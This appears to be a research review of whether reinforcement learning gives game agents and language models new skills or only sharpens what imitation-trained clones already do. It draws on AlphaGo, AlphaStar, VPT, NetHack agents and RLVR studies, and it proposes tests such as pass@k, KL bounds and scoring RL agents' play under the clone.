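The team also cloned RL-trained agents in eight Atari games. In seven, the clones' scores leveled off at the demonstrator's average. In the eighth, Space Invaders, the team didn't use enough computation to find out whether they would. In NetHack, the clones' scores leveled off well below AutoAscend's, possibly because the clones can't see everything AutoAscend uses. Larger clones can therefore remove the part of RL's gain that comes from catching up with the demonstrator, but these results show no sign of clones surpassing the demonstrator.

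Scale changes the NetHack comparison considerably. RL with kickstarting doubled the score of the clone that Wołczyk and colleagues started from, but the resulting score is only 1.4 times that of the later clone by Tuyls and colleagues, which used no RL. The lower factor isn't a reliable estimate of what RL adds either, because the later clone also had more information about the game and its score comes from a single training run. Nobody has reported the effect of adding RL to the later clone.

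An earlier agent that combined cloning with RL scored 2,809. The larger clone scored almost three times as much, though it was trained without any reward. The network that Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned was also larger than earlier ones, with 33 million parameters instead of 6 million. Much of its lead over older RL agents therefore comes from a better clone.

There is less evidence on how scale affects playing strength in other games. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) reports that clones of people playing the combat game Bleeding Edge improve regularly with scale, but it measures how well they predict actions, not how well they play. In StarCraft II, for example, removing the memory module made the clone worse at predicting actions but better at playing. In Pokémon, Grigsby and colleagues found that larger networks helped clones more consistently than they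 helped RL agents, so a comparison between small networks may overstate RL's advantage.

Developers now train imitation agents on many games at once. *NitroGen* describes an agent that learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) describes clones trained on more than 8,300 hours of human play, the best of which could compete with people in several 3D games. Adding RL to a small clone in such a game may only teach it what a larger clone would have learned by imitation.

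### Camera view, action limits and game length

AlphaStar saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues found that their clone beat the "elite" built-in bot in 87% of games with the camera and 96% without it. The difference is about 220 Elo points, as much as the Protoss clone gained from fine-tuning on top players' wins. If an RL agent could see the whole map and its clone could not, the measured gain from RL would include those points.

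Such differences can affect comparisons with people. In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch, although Wünsch wasn't playing his usual race. It had no camera restriction and looser limits on its actions than the later version. A prototype with the camera restriction then lost a game to Komincz.

In the ladder test, the clones and the final agents played under the same restrictions, so none of the gap comes from one side having an easier interface. But the restrictions may affect RL more than cloning, so the amount RL adds may depend on the action limit the agent trains under. The normal limit did not change the clone's strength. In the small RL experiment, agents reached 1,540 Elo with the normal limit and did worse when the team loosened it or tightened it sharply. Vinyals and colleagues suggest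 that an agent allowed to act faster may spend its training on controlling individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

In NetHack, game length matters because a character that survives longer has more time to score. The kickstarted agent's games lasted 38,635 steps on average. In their own experiments with RL from random weights, Tuyls and colleagues cut games off after 5,000 steps and used a reduced set of actions, so the scores from the two experiments aren't comparable. A short limit would also hide much of RL's gain if the agent had mainly learned to stay alive. The limit makes the team's forecast of when RL would reach the average human score of 127,000 even less reliable, because an agent would need to earn about 25 points per step to reach that score in 5,000 steps, and the kickstarted agent earned about 0.3.

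The number of test games is a smaller problem for AlphaStar. Errors in the individual ratings partly cancel in the average over the three races. If the clones' ratings are as precise as the final agents', the average gain of 2,353 MMR is accurate to within about 210 points, with 95% confidence. The ladder results could also overstate RL's gain, because the clones played only 30 games from new accounts and their ratings may still have been rising at the end, as the midpoint agents' were.

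### Training on the quantity being tested

RL trains an agent to increase the quantity that researchers later measure, while cloning trains it only to predict actions. In Go and StarCraft II, this difference is mostly harmless to the comparison because winning is the purpose of the game. In NetHack, RL's apparent gain depends on the measure, since Piterbarg and colleagues' agents scored higher after RL but got no deeper into the dungeon.

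Even the ranking of two RL agents can change with the measure. Wołczyk and colleagues' agent with elastic weight consolidation scored about half as much as the one with rehearsal, but it did better on a separate measure of finding staircases to other levels, 82 against 70. The kickstarted agent led on both measures.

A comparison can also be biased toward cloning, for example when researchers judge AlphaGo Zero and a weaker network trained on human games by how well each predicts professionals' moves.

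### Opponents unlike those in training

A rating measures play against a particular set of opponents. Against other programs, the final AlphaStar was about 1,420 Elo points above its fine-tuned clone. Against people on the ladder, the gap was 2,353 MMR, or roughly 1,200 Elo points using the conversion for players of similar strength. Both estimates are too rough to prove that RL helped less against people, but they show that the gain can vary by a few hundred points depending on how it is tested.

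Nearly all the programs that Mathieu and colleagues used as opponents had learned from the same human games, so they were unlikely to play anything very unusual. Vinyals and colleagues, however, tested the league's main agents against 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents did better against them as training went on. In the small experiment, plain self-play gave a high Elo rating but made the agent more likely to lose to its own earlier versions, a weakness that would not have been visible from the rating alone.

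Such weaknesses can be serious in Go programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that play Go badly but beat KataGo in nearly every game. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three kinds of defense, including a different network design. Some stopped the known opponents, but all the resulting programs remained vulnerable to newly trained ones.

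Since changing the network design didn't help, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may have little incentive to explore other ways of playing. Self-play made these programs far stronger than people in ordinary games, but that strength doesn't carry over to every opponent. Both teams attacked programs that had learned from self-play, so it is unclear whether an agent trained to imitate human games would have the same weakness.

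### How to make the comparison fair

A fair experiment would start with the strongest clone that developers can make from the demonstrations. They would then train four copies of it with the same network, inputs, controls and amount of computation:

- One copy continues cloning, including on the best players' wins.
- One uses offline RL, so it learns from the results of the recorded games but plays no new ones.
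- One plays new games and learns the demonstrator's choices in the situations it reaches, as in DAgger, without any reward.
- One plays new games and learns from reward.

The difference between the last copy and the first is what RL adds beyond more imitation. The third copy shows how much of that comes from practice in new situations. Training the third copy would be impractical in StarCraft II, where people would have to label billions of steps, but might be feasible in NetHack, where the demonstrator is a program.

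Each copy needs several training runs, because a single run can succeed or fail by luck. Each copy should also play at its own best sampling temperature. The test opponents should include some that no copy trained against and some trained to beat each copy, with the same training effort spent against each. In games like NetHack, researchers should also report measures that the agent was not rewarded for.

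If one copy wins every game against another, the match can't show how large the gap is. Researchers can measure it by saving versions during training and matching each against the next. About 740 games between two versions of similar strength are enough to measure the gap to within 25 Elo points with 95% confidence. With ten such steps from the clone to the final agent, the total would be accurate to within about 80 points, which is small compared with AlphaStar's lead of 1,420.

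## How to tell a new skill from a sharpened one

If a new skill meant behavior that the clone could never produce, RL would not have taught any of these agents one. A policy network turns its scores into probabilities with exponentials (a *softmax*), which are never zero, so every legal action, and therefore every possible game, has some probability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the texts a language model can write. But suppose a clone of weak Go players needs 75 particular moves to play a perfect game and gives each one a probability of 1 in 10,000. It will play that game about once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts.

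The strict definition also depends on how the clone samples. At temperature zero, every move except its first choice has zero probability, so any change in its first choice would count as a new skill.

### Counting attempts

A usable definition has to state a number of attempts. Let s be the probability that one attempt succeeds, added up over all the different ways of succeeding. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds:

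pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Researchers usually estimate it from a larger number of attempts, n, of which c succeeded:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. If 2 of 64 attempts succeed, the estimate for pass@8 is 24%.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its definitions on this measure. An agent's *capability boundary* is the set of problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts, each with a fixed number of interaction rounds. RL achieves *capability expansion* if the trained agent can solve a problem that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. It achieves *efficiency improvement* if both can solve a problem but the trained agent is more likely to succeed on a single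 attempt.

Allowing unlimited attempts would bring back the difficulty with the strict definition, because a softmax policy that can write down the right answer will eventually do so. In practice, Zhai and colleagues count what an agent solves in 64 attempts. An agent that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so two tests of the same agent would give different results on that problem about half the time. A few newly solved problems are therefore weak evidence of a new skill unless the number that the agent can no longer solve after training is clearly smaller. Wu and colleagues count both gains and losses by sorting problems into those that both models solve, only one solves, or neither solves. Studies of games should count losses too, since RL can narrow an agent's play, as it seems to have done with AlphaStar's Zerg army.

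If a clone fails in all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. VPT's early-game clone made no wooden pickaxe in 1,000 hour-long Minecraft episodes, so its true rate could be as high as 0.3%. After RL, the agent made iron pickaxes, which normally require a wooden one first, in more than 80% of ten-minute episodes. RL therefore made wooden pickaxes at least about 270 times as likely. The evidence that RL gave Dreamer 4 a new skill in finding diamonds is much weaker. Its clone found none in 1,000 episodes and its RL agent found them in 0.7%, which could be only two or three times the clone's true rate.

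A test can also include far fewer attempts than training does. VPT's RL stage lasted about 1.3 million episodes. A behavior that the clone produces once in 100,000 episodes would almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000, but RL would have about 13 chances to reinforce it even if the agent didn't improve along the way. The behavior would then count as a new skill by the practical definition, even though RL had reinforced something the clone already did.

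### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose a task takes ten correct decisions. The clone makes each one correctly with a probability of 0.5, and the RL agent with a probability of 0.95. The clone then completes the task in about 0.1% of its attempts (0.5¹⁰), and the RL agent in about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The clone's chance of succeeding at least once is 9% in 100 attempts, 62% in 1,000, and practically 100% in 10,000. Whether a study counts the RL agent's improvement as a new skill or as sharpening could therefore depend on how many attempts it gives the clone.

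The length of the task matters even more.

| Decisions | Clone succeeds | RL agent succeeds | Clone succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 77% | Practically 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 60% | 62% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 36% | 0.1% |

In every row, RL had the same effect on each decision. The clone already chose correctly half of the time, and RL made it do so more often. Over 20 decisions, this modest sharpening looks like a completely new skill.

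But a low success rate doesn't show that this is what happened. Another clone might get nine of the ten decisions right 95% of the time and the last one right only 0.15% of the time. It would also complete the task about once in 1,024 attempts, so pass@k would be about the same for both clones. But to reach 60%, RL would have to teach the second clone a decision it almost never makes. Researchers have to look at individual decisions to distinguish these cases.

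### What a KL penalty allows

A KL penalty limits how far RL can move a policy from its clone, and in the simplest case there is an exact formula for the result. Let y be a *trajectory*, meaning all the actions in one attempt, R(y) its reward and π₀ the clone. RL then looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where β is now the weight of the penalty, not the sampling temperature. The probabilities π(y) have to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles this condition with a Lagrange multiplier λ and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

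R(y) − β (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

so the new policy is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) writes it, Z is the average of exp(R(y)/β) over the clone's own attempts. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique. The same exponential form is much older than RL for language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution.

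Since Z is an average, it can't be smaller than exp(R_min/β), where R_min is the lowest possible reward. This gives an upper limit on how much more probable any trajectory can become:

π(y) / π₀(y) ≤ exp((R_max − R_min) / β)

With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and β = 0.1, the limit is e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸. The table shows the limit for other values of β and how often the ideal policy would win if training started from each of two clones.

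| β | Largest possible increase | If the clone wins 1 in 1,024 | If the clone wins 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 0.7% | 1 in 135 million |
| 0.5 | 55 times | 5% | 1 in 18 million |
| 0.2 | 22,000 times | 96% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.1 | 490 million times | Over 99.99% | 33% |

A strong KL penalty confines RL to things the clone does fairly often. With a weak one, behavior too rare for anyone to see in the clone can become routine, so a team's use of a KL penalty is no evidence that RL only sharpened the clone. Even with a penalty as weak as β = 0.1, some behavior stays out of reach. In Minecraft, a policy with a 50% chance of attacking a tree at each step collects a log with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, and the best policy under that penalty would still collect one in fewer than one in two billion attempts.

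The formula also keeps the clone's proportions between trajectories with the same reward. If the clone wins by early attacks nine times as often as by long games, so does the ideal policy. In this sense the ideal policy is always a reweighted clone, even if the reweighting is large enough to count as a new skill in any realistic test.

Training may not find the ideal policy. If the clone wins once in a billion games and the agent plays a million, it will probably never see a win to reinforce, whatever the value of β. VPT's failure to smelt iron may be an example.

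Chance events also complicate the bound, because an agent can choose its actions but not the roll of a die. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore works backward from the end of the game and reweights each action by the value of the situations it leads to, leaving the odds of chance events unchanged. The bound still holds for each decision but not for a whole trajectory. If an agent makes a good decision, has bad luck and then recovers with another good decision, both decisions become more probable, and the two increases together can exceed the bound. The total KL divergence over a game still can't be more than the reward range divided by β, a looser limit, because the penalty would then exceed any possible gain in reward.

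The bound also doesn't carry over directly to the agents in this report. In Minecraft and in NetHack's kickstarting, the researchers weakened the penalty during training, which raises the limit. For NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues also used a different penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which protects old skills but hardly increases when the new policy adds something the clone didn't do. For a single decision with the same rewards and β = 0.1, the best policy under this penalty takes the right action 95% of the time even if the clone almost never took it.

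### What lowering the temperature recovers

The easiest test is to sample from the clone at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature adds no information about which actions win, so any improvement must come from what the clone had already learned.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the word "sharpening" for this kind of change, in which a model moves toward outputs that it already rates highly, without any outside reward. Their definition is narrower than the one in this report, which includes sharpening by wins and scores. In their main example, the reward is the model's own log-probability for an output. Putting that into the KL formula gives

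π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

which is the original model at a lower temperature, applied to whole trajectories. Ordinary low-temperature sampling applies it to one action at a time, and the results can differ. Suppose a clone opens with A 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each full line has a probability of 20%. It opens with B 40% of the time and then plays one continuation 90% of the time, which gives that line 36%. At a temperature near zero the clone opens with A, although its most probable line starts with B. A low temperature can therefore miss some of what sharpening would recover.

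In StarCraft II, Mathieu and colleagues tested clones and offline RL agents at two temperatures against the "very hard" built-in bot.

| Temperature | Clone | Fine-tuned clone | Offline actor-critic | Emphatic offline actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 95% | 98% | 97% |

The clone gained about 58 Elo points from the lower temperature. At a temperature of 1, the offline actor-critic was about 161 points ahead of the clone, so the lower temperature recovered a little over a third of RL's gain. But lowering the temperature helped the RL agents at least as much. The clone couldn't match what these agents had learned from the results of games just by making fewer random choices.

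The effect can be far larger in chess. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on games by players rated up to 1000, giving it only the text of the games, without a board or the rules. At a temperature near zero, the model was nearly 500 points stronger than the best player it had copied. The researchers call this *transcendence*.

They then looked for the source of the improvement in 100 games that this model played against the chess program Stockfish. According to Stockfish's evaluations, the lower temperature raised the average expected chance of winning per move from 37.8% to only 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. The model chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time, up from 23%. It seems to have gained most of its strength by avoiding blunders in a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues describe this as removing errors and say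 it is not evidence of novel reasoning.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less varied data. In common positions, these players agreed with each other more than the weaker players did, so a majority vote had fewer individual mistakes to correct.

A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), shows the same effect with invented facts. The researchers simulated experts who each knew some facts correctly and had random false beliefs about the rest, then trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's at temperature 1.

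Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways for a model to surpass its sources that don't depend on averaging out errors. In *skill selection*, experts write mostly about what they know, so the model learns each subject from people who are good at it. In *skill generalization*, the model combines facts that no single expert knew all of. A clone of StarCraft II players could learn its openings from one group and its fighting from another. An agent that plays better than all its demonstrators may therefore have learned nothing from RL.

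### Knowledge that a clone doesn't use

A clone can also contain knowledge that hardly affects its moves, and lowering the temperature won't bring it out. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Maia-2, a chess network that predicts what a person with a given rating would play. The paper collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones.

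The researchers first trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from Maia-2's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy was almost the same whichever rating Maia-2 was imitating. The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns this activity into a move and contains 8.2% of the network's parameters. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of positions in which the network's first choice was the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%.

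This result separates whether a skill is new from where the knowledge behind it came from, two questions that are easy to confuse. If RL had made the same change, the better moves could count as a new skill, since a skill is what an agent does, but the knowledge behind them would still have come from imitation. The result doesn't show that clones generally learn much more than they use in play, because Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 gets right when it imitates stronger players and used its own high-rating moves as the correct answers.

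In a comparison with an RL agent, a clone that takes a rating as an input should play at its best setting, as the clone by Mathieu and colleagues did.

### Tests that look inside the game

Taking the clone's best result from k attempts directly tests the practical definition, but k has to be realistic and the same for every agent. In a two-player game, success also has to mean beating a particular opponent. AlphaGo's imitation network won almost a fifth of its games against the RL network. At a 20% win rate, it would win at least one of ten such games 89% of the time. Winning such a game was therefore not a new skill, even though RL made the network clearly stronger.

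Starting the clone from late in the game shows whether it has later skills that its early mistakes keep it from using. It also makes rare successes easier to measure. In the ten-decision task, the clone succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If it starts after the fifth decision, it succeeds once in 32. Researchers can measure each half separately and multiply the two rates to estimate the full success rate. The estimate may be too high if the starting positions come from an expert's games, because the clone would usually reach the halfway point in a worse position.

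Wołczyk and colleagues started agents late in NetHack games to see which abilities fine-tuning destroys, and the same method can also show what an agent trained by imitation could do before RL.

Another test is to score the RL agent's games under the clone. At each step, researchers compare the probabilities that the two policies gave to the action the agent took:

log [π(y) / π₀(y)] = Σₜ log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)]

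Chance events cancel out because they are equally likely under both policies. For a successful attempt at the ten-decision task, the sum is 6.4 for both of the clones described earlier. Each step contributes 0.64 for the clone that gets each decision right half the time, while a single decision contributes the entire 6.4 for the clone with one very weak decision. Of these tests, only this one can identify exactly which decisions RL changed.

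The total probability of a game is meaningless by itself, because even the clone's own games are extremely improbable. A StarCraft II player takes about 1,250 actions per game, and if the clone gave each of them a probability of 0.5, the whole game would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁷⁶. Researchers should therefore look for single actions or short sequences that are much less probable under the clone than those in its own play. Zhai and colleagues scored their agent's successful attempts under the base model in this way, with separate results for its searches and its reasoning. Wołczyk and colleagues made the reverse comparison with a robot arm. They measured how probable the original policy's actions were under the fine-tuned policy, which shows what the agent forgot.

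Researchers can also list what the agent does before and after RL. Baker and colleagues report that VPT's base clone hunted animals, swam, took items from village chests and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself. After RL, the best agent explored caves, mined in efficient patterns, returned to crafting tables it had placed earlier and burned old wooden pickaxes as fuel. These are plausible new skills, but the team did not report how often the clone did the same things. Researchers making such a list can easily miss behavior that is rare or that they did not think to look for.

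Games against unfamiliar opponents show whether the agent has improved in general or has only learned the weaknesses of its training opponents. An agent can pass this test through sharpening alone, so passing doesn't show that it has learned a new skill.

### Which tests researchers have run

The table shows which of these tests the main studies of each game reported.

| Test | Go (AlphaGo) | StarCraft II | Minecraft | NetHack |
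|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the clone's temperature | Not reported | Yes, in the offline RL study | Not reported | Not reported |
| Give the clone k attempts | Partly: it won almost a fifth of games against the RL network | Partly: win rates against bots and other agents | Yes: 1,000 episodes | Not reported |
| Start the clone from late states | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes: level 4 and Sokoban |
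| Score the RL agent's play under the clone | Only for move 37, which the full program chose | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| List behaviors before and after | Not reported | Partly: counts of units and buildings | Yes | Partly: dungeon depth |
| Try unfamiliar opponents or worlds | Yes: Pachi | Yes: people on the ladder, and races not used in RL | Yes: a new world every episode | Yes: a new dungeon every game |

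The best evidence of a new skill is in Minecraft, where the clone had 1,000 attempts and each step toward a diamond is easy to recognize. The evidence is weakest for AlphaGo's RL network, because its clone could already beat it fairly often.

In StarCraft II, beating opponents as strong as the final AlphaStar was a new skill by the practical definition, but it is unknown whether the final agent also took individual actions that the clone would hardly ever have taken. Checking would have taken little extra work, because the agent's action probabilities were already compared with the clone's throughout training to compute the KL penalty.

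## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning teaches or elicits in language models

Developers train language models in much the same order as AlphaGo and AlphaStar. A *base model* first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, so it learns to imitate the people who wrote it. RL then rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as the result of a math problem or code that passes its tests. Researchers agree that this second stage raises scores, but they disagree about whether it only elicits answers the base model could already reach or can also teach new abilities.

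Most of the experiments use an RL method called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and attempt i gets the credit

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ and s are the group's mean and standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a credit of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing directly from that problem, much as VPT's agent learned nothing from a furnace it never managed to use.

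### Base models that overtake their RL versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL. They gave the models many attempts at each of a set of math, programming and visual problems. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models (those without RL) caught up and then solved more problems. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

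On problems from AIME, an American competition for high-school students, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL version could. Yue and colleagues also scored the RL version's solutions under the base model and found them about as probable as the solutions the base model itself tends to produce. That test covered only two problems, and it averages over all the tokens in a solution. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base model would raise the average negative log-probability by only about 0.009, so the test could easily miss a few very unlikely steps.

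Imitation did expand what a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat the corresponding base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Better demonstrations also greatly improved agents trained by imitation in StarCraft II and Minecraft.

Six RL methods gave nearly the same results. Sampling from the RL version at a higher temperature didn't close the gap. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. This is surprising because such penalties preserved skills in NetHack, but Yue and colleagues tried only one, very small, weight.

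### How RL loses solutions

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition math three times. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to an average of 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%.

The losses were concentrated on problems that the base model solved rarely, but often enough to succeed within a few hundred attempts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. RL then seldom reinforces the right solution, while training on other problems keeps narrowing the range of the model's answers. To test this explanation, Zhou replaced RL with a KL penalty on any problem that the base model failed eight times. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, so the usual loss is largely avoidable. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because Zhou reports 654 lost problems of this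 kind but only 201 lost problems overall.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that a trade-off is unavoidable under certain assumptions. In this model, a language model has a fixed set of strategies, and RL changes only how often it uses each one:

wⱼ ∝ w₀ⱼ · exp(τfⱼ)

Here w₀ⱼ is the original probability of strategy j, fⱼ is its average success rate over all problems, and τ grows during training. Suppose strategy A solves 70% of the problems, strategy B solves the other 30%, and the base model uses each half the time. It solves 50% of problems on the first attempt (pass@1) and nearly all of them within 256 attempts (pass@256). If RL raises A's share to 99.9%, pass@1 rises to 70%. But 256 attempts now have only a 23% chance of including strategy B, so pass@256 falls to about 77%.

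The theorem requires each strategy to be the only one that solves certain problems. If one strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem, RL can favor it without losing anything. More importantly, the model doesn't allow RL to invent a strategy or improve an existing one. Liu writes that the theorem settles whether RL adds reasoning, but the theorem assumes that RL cannot.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that an overall decline in pass@k can hide real gains. They tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times. The model began solving some of these early in RL, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. In a similar experiment in *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the model gained the ability to solve 5.4% of problems and lost the ability to solve 6.3%.

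Some apparent gains must be luck, because a single test can miss problems that the model solves rarely. Yuan and colleagues therefore also trained the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training only on problems it already solved tended to lower pass@256.

That result is good evidence that RL can widen the set of problems a model solves, but it seems to have done so more by elicitation than by teaching. The updates contained no correct answers. A group of eight failures still had an effect because the experiment scored each failure as −1 without subtracting the group's mean. The updates made the sampled mistakes less probable, which left more probability for the model's other answers. A training method that Yuan and colleagues built on this idea raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3%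 to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the trained model's pass@256 was within half a percentage point of the base model's.

### Better formatting and random rewards

RL can also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning, if the model learns to format its answers so that the checking program recognizes them. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a strict score, which required the right answer inside the requested tags, and a lenient score, which required only the right answer. Early in training, the strict score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose far more than its lenient score.

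They then looked for changes in the network's internal activity. The parts that RL had strengthened mostly corresponded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and markers around formulas. Artificially strengthening the same parts in the base model had about the same effect as RL:

| Model | Strict score | Answers in the requested tags |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 53.3% |
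| Base model with the same activity strengthened | 19.2% | 60.0% |

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that, in arithmetic, RL changed which outputs a model produced but not its internal representation of reasoning errors.

Du and colleagues also took 29 grade-school math problems that a related model got wrong before RL and right after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is clear evidence of elicitation, but RL had little to teach on these problems. The researchers had chosen them because the base model's single most likely answer was wrong, but the model already solved them in 23.5% of attempts at ordinary temperature.

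After another 2,000 steps of training, the first model's lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then it put 98.3% of its answers in the requested tags, so the later gain came from finding the right answers, although it could still have come from more reliable use of existing skills.

Random rewards are another useful control. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded a math model from the Qwen family with random numbers, and its math scores went up. Such rewards contain no information about math, so they can't have taught the model any. Clay and colleagues explain that training on a narrow set of problems reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if it is usually right. A model from another family, OLMo, fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school math under similar training. A rise in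 a Qwen model's score is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught it anything, unless researchers compare the rise with the effect of random rewards.

### The decisions that RL changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced RL's gain to individual tokens. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems. At each step, they compared the base model's most likely token with its RL version's. If the two differed, they used the RL version's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

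| How the solutions were written | Solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's top token where the two differ | 14.7% |
| Base model with the RL version's token where the two differ | 18.4% |
| RL version | 19.3% |

The RL version's tokens made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90% of the gain. The first word, "Alright", alone accounted for about a third of the gain, presumably because it leads the model to write longer, more careful solutions. The RL version also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places cut its score to 4.5%, so the timing evidently matters. In solutions to problems the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the changes were to ordinary words.

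The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the 4% that came from the RL version amounted to roughly 250 tokens per solution. Each of those tokens also affected everything the base model wrote afterward.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment rules out one simple form of sharpening as the explanation for RL's gains. They sampled solutions from the base model in a way that approximates lowering the temperature for the whole solution at once. This brought no consistent gain on AIME, and on an easier benchmark it raised the score from 71.1% to only 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. RL therefore added information about which choices lead to correct answers, as offline RL did in StarCraft II.

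But those choices may still have been common in the base model. The paper's subtitle calls them decisions "the base model would not make", which here means they were not its first choice. A second-choice token can have a probability of 40%. In that case RL would only have to make existing good choices more reliable, as in the example of ten decisions in a row.

The combined system also did well with many attempts, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL version and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be chance, but its lead over the RL version is statistically significant. A system can therefore keep RL's good decisions without losing as much variety as RL does. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove RL created lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

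### Skills composed from simpler ones

A model may be able to do two things separately but not one after the other. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues showed in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (ICLR 2026) that RL can teach a model to combine simple skills it already has.

*Select and Improve* reports a different result on problems that chained together several calculations, each using the answer to the one before. Before RL, the model learned from worked examples. When these included chains of two calculations, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. When they included only single calculations, RL on the same long chains brought no improvement, although the model could do each calculation on its own.

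How often the model chains two steps correctly before RL could explain both results. RL can reinforce correct chains if the model occasionally produces them. When it almost never does, a few worked examples may be enough to get RL started, much as extra cloning on early-game videos seems to have let RL learn smelting in Minecraft. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two experiments also used different tasks.

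Other experiments show which training conditions help. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models had to carry out a series of insertions and deletions. RL on mixed series clearly improved performance on such series, while RL on single steps gave little or no gain. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models prepared for RL by learning the simple skills first did better than models that practiced the combined task from the start, given the same number of examples.

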